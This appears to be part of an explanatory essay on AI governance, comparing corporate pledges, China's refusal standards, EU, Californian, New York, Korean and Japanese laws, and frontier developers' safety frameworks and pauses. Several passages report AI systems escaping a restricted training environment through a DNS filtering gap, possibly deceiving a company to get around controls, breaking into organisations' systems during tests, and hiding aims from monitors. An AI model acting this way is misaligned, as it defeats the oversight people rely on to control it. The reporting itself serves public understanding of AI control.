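One problem with letting suppliers set the limits is that they can easily change their minds. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which Google promised not to build weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

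When Google dropped both promises in February 2025, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims.

Amodei also wants democracies to lead in AI, yet he kept limits of the kind Google gave up. Google's reason is a better argument for dropping limits on weapons than on surveillance, since democracies don't obviously need to violate accepted surveillance norms to lead. Employees helped bring about Google's pledge, but executives didn't need their consent to withdraw it.

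### China and Ukraine

In China the government decides what AI may generate, and a company cannot openly refuse. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. To test compliance, a 2024 technical standard requires a company to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of them, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer.

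These requirements are much easier to check than "be fair", but that doesn't make them good. A student who asks a Chinese chatbot about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 will probably get no useful answer. An official might say the chatbot has protected social stability, while the student might say it has hidden her country's history from her. The best argument for letting a government decide is that its citizens can vote it out, and she can't do that.

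Ukraine's government has to decide which uses of AI are good during a war. According to ABC News, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the UN in September 2026 that AI might soon be making combat decisions itself, and that his country needs peace before then. A year earlier, he asked for global rules on AI in weapons. Ukraine also depends on partially autonomous weapons, which Amodei calls vital to the defence of democracy.

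Zelenskyy's position is consistent, because a country can want everyone to follow a rule without being willing to follow it alone. If a pilot chooses a target and the drone then follows it by itself, Russian jamming can't stop the attack. But if jamming improves until the pilot can't see the target, Ukraine will be tempted to let the drone choose. A company in San Francisco can refuse to supply such a drone and lose a contract, but a Ukrainian commander who refuses to use one may lose soldiers. The commander also has more to fear from Russian drones that choose their own targets.

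### What does the public want?

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that surveys have found widespread scepticism about AI in many cultures, and that it has grown in recent years. A politician can learn little from this about which particular uses people support, because someone who worries about losing his job to AI may still want the army to have more of it.

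Carroll and colleagues had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between AI products for medicine, finance and education that differed in how well they met 11 ethical principles. In an ordinary survey people can say that every principle matters, but choices like these force them to give something up.

Overall, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, and less about sustainability and solidarity. Doing good, the closest of the 11 principles to "AI for good", was not among the top three. Preferences varied by country and type of product, so a company that followed its users' wishes would have to build different products for different places.

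The largest group, 47% of participants, had no particular preference except that somebody should be responsible. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged", which seems a little unfair. Most of us don't study the rules for storing chicken either, but we expect an inspector to enforce them. The finding is a reason to have good regulators, though it doesn't show which uses they should forbid. The participants were also choosing products as customers, and someone who wants a private medical app may have quite different views about surveillance of suspected terrorists.

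### Giving more people a say

Legislation is the most obvious way to settle such disputes, because legislatures debate in public and their laws bind both the government and its suppliers. Congress could have banned or authorised either of the uses that Anthropic refused, and neither Amodei nor Hegseth would then have had to decide. Legislatures have already changed what companies may do with AI in civilian life, most clearly through the EU's AI Act. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a similar law in the United States would not have settled this dispute.

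A citizens' assembly gives a small, randomly chosen group of people time to hear evidence and debate it before they make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, where 60 people met over three weekends. Their recommendations were advisory, and no major law has followed from them. Assemblies can matter more when politicians have agreed to act on the results. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendations on abortion led to a 2018 referendum in which voters changed the constitution. An assembly on autonomous weapons would be harder to run well, because members would need military information that the government keeps secret, and officials who chose what to show them could influence the outcome.

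AI companies have also asked the public what values their models should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Roughly half of the resulting principles matched Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on the company's, but showed less bias in tests. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this work, about respecting disability rights, to the list it used to train Claude. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people for similar input in 2025 and revised some of its guidelines for how models should behave.

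These changes are real but small. The companies chose the questions and could reject any answer they disliked. They asked how a chatbot should talk to its users, but not which governments should be able to buy it.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, would involve the public after a model's release as well. In *Who’s in charge here?* (Simon, 2026), a report on a Harvard panel, he warns against letting a fixed list of organisations evaluate AI, and wants ordinary people to be able to report faults. A deaf user may well notice a problem that no expert thought to test. Such reports would help most with faults that everyone recognises. They wouldn't resolve a dispute over values, because one user might report a model for refusing to discuss weapons and another might report it for discussing them.

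These methods mostly serve people in the countries that build or regulate AI. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans, and Amodei supports using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence. Neither side of the dispute would protect a teacher in Nairobi, and she can't vote in American elections or join an assembly in Belgium. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none of seven major international non-UN initiatives on AI governance.

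These countries do have votes at the UN. In September 2026, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned there that "today's hesitation" could become "tomorrow's catastrophe", according to ABC News. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, opposed it. The resolution led to more talks but did not forbid any country to build or use such weapons.

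## Which rules do the work that the principle cannot?

While diplomats were still discussing autonomous weapons, several legislatures passed AI laws and the largest AI companies wrote rules for themselves. Each of these rules sets a narrower requirement than "use AI for good", such as not selling a certain product or reporting accidents by a deadline. We can compare them using the same six questions we asked about the restaurant's raw chicken: who has to comply, which acts count, where the threshold is, what counts as evidence, who judges, and what happens after a breach.

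### Bans on named uses

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI in the EU. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. For example, companies may not scrape photographs of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

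The EU describes these practices as an "unacceptable" risk. That word alone would help an employer no more than "evil" does, but legislators listed the practices it covers before the law took effect, so a call-centre manager who wants emotion-reading software only has to check the list.

The list has since grown to ten. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, apply to selling such a system as well as using it.

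These two bans were harder to write than the one on reading emotions, because many image generators can produce such pictures even if their makers don't intend it. The law therefore also covers a system that could foreseeably produce them, unless its provider has taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists measures that the legislators discussed, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and reviewing pictures before the user sees them. If a company does all this and one bad request in a thousand still gets through, its lawyers will have to guess whether the measures were adequate until a regulator or a court decides. The standard is still vague, but a judge can compare one company's filters with another's, which is much easier than deciding whether a company is good.

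Some of the most visible enforcement against AI companies has relied on laws that are not specific to AI. Paul Weiss also reports that the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations, without waiting for the new bans, into AI-generated sexualised images, including those from X's Grok tool. They used older laws on online platforms and personal data, and the AI Act does not apply in Britain anyway.

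A ban covers only the harms that legislators have thought of, and the two new bans came almost two years after the first eight. The EU has also postponed its rules for many uses that it wants to allow under conditions. Systems it classes as high-risk, including software that assesses loan applicants, will need risk management and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that these duties will apply to many systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to others from 2028. People wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software will have to wait 16 months longer for this law to help them.

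### Duties on developers

A list of banned uses does little to control a frontier model, which has thousands of uses, most of them harmless. The EU, California and New York therefore also regulate the developer. All three identify the models they cover partly by the number of calculations used in training, because a company can estimate this before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

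The number of calculations is a poor measure of danger, though, because a developer that trains more efficiently can build a more dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test their models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. For example, developers have ten days to report an incident involving a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

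Under the code, a developer must also decide whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" before going ahead, using criteria it writes itself. The Commission's AI Office can challenge the criteria or the decision. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company chooses most of its framework's contents, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework it published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

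*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks their claims about those safeguards. A year after the law passed, California still had to make basic decisions about how to apply it, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

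The choice about incidents matters because SB 53 has a high threshold for a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue that either way. Singer and colleagues rightly want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, since regulators can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster.

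New York's RAISE Act is similar but will not take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

These fines are tiny for the companies that matter most. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's 3% would be roughly $2 billion for a year of revenue at that rate. In the earlier example of two companies tempted to cut their tests, each could gain $2 billion by hurrying, so California's fine would not change their decision, but the EU's might. State fines may still have some effect, since a public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could drive customers away.

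The laws also cover models less fully before release, even though the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both California and the EU, applies the company's process to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal use.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have each tried to promote and regulate AI in a single law. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for public support of data centres, training data and start-ups. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce the risks. Companies have extra duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes software for screening loans.

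The Act lists the fields covered by the vague term "high-impact", and a company that is still unsure can ask the science ministry to decide, which is much quicker than waiting for a lawsuit. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. The largest fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

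Japan's 2025 act goes further toward promoting AI. It set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires companies to try to cooperate with government policy. If someone uses AI to violate people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance. But the act sets no technical threshold and no fines, though Japanese laws on copyright, privacy and crime still apply to AI. A company that sells a lot in Japan may well follow official guidance to protect its reputation. A foreign developer with few Japanese customers has less reason to, and the act gives the government few other ways to put pressure on it.

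### How a capability threshold works

AI companies' own rules depend more on what a model can do than on its size. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has to add stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the High threshold in a field such as cybersecurity until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs such safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold is roughly the point at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

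OpenAI had to apply this in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If Astra had clearly been only High, the framework would have let OpenAI continue training it and finish the safeguards before release. Because it might be Critical, OpenAI also had to consider what the model could do from inside the company's own research computers. It paused some training and strengthened its security. When it later made Astra's strongest hacking abilities available, it limited them to trusted testers at first.

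The framework answers most of the six questions, but OpenAI's own executives make the judgments. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. These people decide what "sufficiently" means, and their company may lose customers each week it delays a model.

The company can also change the thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had recently updated two of its thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be sensible, since a test designed for old models may be useless for new ones. But an outsider would want to know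 whether the company changed the threshold before or after a model reached it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to deploy. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold even after that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI had upgraded the environments they ran in, so their restart depended more on those upgrades than on the two-week date.

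OpenAI also introduced a fairly precise rule for pausing a run. Automatic monitors inspect a model's activity as it produces each piece of text, and should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This is a good rule for people under pressure because it requires them to stop when they are unsure. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, according to SmarterX.

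The rule has two weaknesses. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, and the monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which research has found does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their aims.

In August, Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. According to Axios, it argued that its guardrails prevented the sort of misaligned behaviour that might require one. The argument was surprising because Claude models had by then broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

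On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and gained limited internet access. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

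In October, OpenAI said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November it had a system that could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Monitors now stop the job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report. This removes the hour of delay for escapes like the one in September.

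The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its first set of repairs, so those repairs were not enough. Still, the company gave up 11 days of training on its best models, in a race where a few months can separate first place from third. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI waited long enough. An escape is an obvious reason to stop, but somebody has to judge when it is safe to start again, and both times OpenAI made that judgement itself.

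### Asking a developer to show that a model is safe

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* three days before it resumed training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Engineers already use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. A safety case requires the developer to stop unless it can give good reasons to carry on, whereas a capability threshold lets it continue until a test shows a reason to stop.

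OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "aspirational" because new and unpredictable behaviour can appear whenever models become more capable. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November OpenAI also required a review each time a model moved from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

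Anthropic's August risk report is an example of such an argument. The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it had not noticed was very unlikely to affect everything a model did. It also argued that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some of these claims were wrong. A reader who doubts one claim can work out how much of the conclusion depends on it. But words such as "unlikely" and "low" are vague, and Anthropic chose them. The report also includes a review by Claude, which would be poor evidence if Claude were misaligned.

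METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has checked parts of this argument. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed in October that the risk from misalignment was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and, to its credit, did neither. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is not fully independent.

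In November METR reviewed the risk that AI could speed up AI research too much. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). If a company and its reviewer can't agree whether a model has crossed the threshold, the company may add the safeguards too late.

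METR had much better access for this work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence because it might help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, because publishing a method for faster AI research would make the race worse. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR, which can't order Anthropic to do anything. A regulator could read the same evidence in secret and act on it.

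### Amodei's outline

Under the law that Amodei outlined on 30 November, the government would make many of the judgements that companies now make. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. Parekh explains that these developers would have to assess each frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would check it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block its training as well as its release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks.

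Amodei also wants to stop companies from training or deploying models whose abilities have grown without a matching improvement in safety and security. He had considered limiting the computing power companies use for research, but now prefers this rule because it rewards developers for making their models safer.

The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one. How much this would slow the company depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose its next model needs a year of research with the old tools, and the new model doubles the speed of research. If the company could use the new model immediately, it would finish in six months. If it has to wait 90 days, it can keep working with the old tools in the meantime, so it loses only 45 days. In general:

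delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/speed-up)

If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same 90-day wait would delay the company's research by 81 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI does most of the research, which is the situation Amodei is worried about. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay its research by only a week if research speed doubled. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this wait as a small first step.

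Critics have several objections besides Sacks's complaint that the plan would favour large companies. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Amodei's outline came out 12 days later and is more specific than most such proposals, but an agency would still have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable and when its safeguards match its abilities. Two honest officials could easily disagree, as Anthropic and METR did about the early warning threshold.

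In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September plan because bank supervisors are effective only when serious government penalties back them. The new outline largely answers this objection, since an agency that can stop a training run has a stronger penalty than almost any fine. OpenAI's proposal of the same day is more vulnerable to it because, as Parekh points out, the proposal includes no role for the government and no enforcement.

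But the power to stop training could also be abused. A defence secretary could use it to punish a company for criticising the government, a risk Anthropic understands better than most after its dispute with Hegseth. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but courts might take months to correct an unfair decision, and in that time the developer could fall behind other frontier developers.

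Mowshowitz, by contrast, worries that the plan is too weak. He thinks Amodei must believe that careful work and moderate caution can make AI safe, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense. If nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems, waiting 90 days and then building them would only postpone the problem.

He also has reason to read the final text closely. He wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a leaked bill drafted by the company would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's outline, published five weeks later, would leave states more freedom. The liability rules it would preserve depend on "reasonable care", which judges and juries would have to define case by case.

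### The rules compared

The table shows how each set of rules answers the six questions. Quotation marks indicate the words that somebody still has to interpret.

| Rules | Who has to comply? | Which acts count? | Where is the threshold? | What is the evidence? | Who judges? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who sells or uses AI in the EU | Ten banned practices | The list itself, plus "reasonable and adequate" safeguards for image generators | Documents, tests and complaints | Regulators, then courts | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
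| EU duties and code for general-purpose AI | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Testing, reducing risks and reporting incidents | 10²⁵ calculations and "acceptable" risk | The developer's framework and reports | The AI Office, then courts | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publishing a framework, following it and reporting incidents | 10²⁶ calculations, and $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers | The attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
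| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with faster reports | Much the same | Published documents and incident reports | A new state office, the attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that serve Korean users | Telling users about AI and managing its risks | "High-impact" uses, or 10²⁶ calculations | Company records and inspections | The science ministry | An order to correct, then up to 30 million won |
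| Japan's 2025 act | Companies that develop or use AI | Cooperating with government policy | None | Government inquiries | The government | Guidance, but no fine |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI | Developing and releasing models | High or Critical ability, with risk "sufficiently" minimised | OpenAI's tests | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight by its board | Whatever OpenAI decides, such as a delay |
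| Amodei's outline | Companies at or near the frontier | Training, internal use and release | Abilities that outgrow safeguards | Outside tests and evaluators inside the company | A government agency | The agency blocks training or release |
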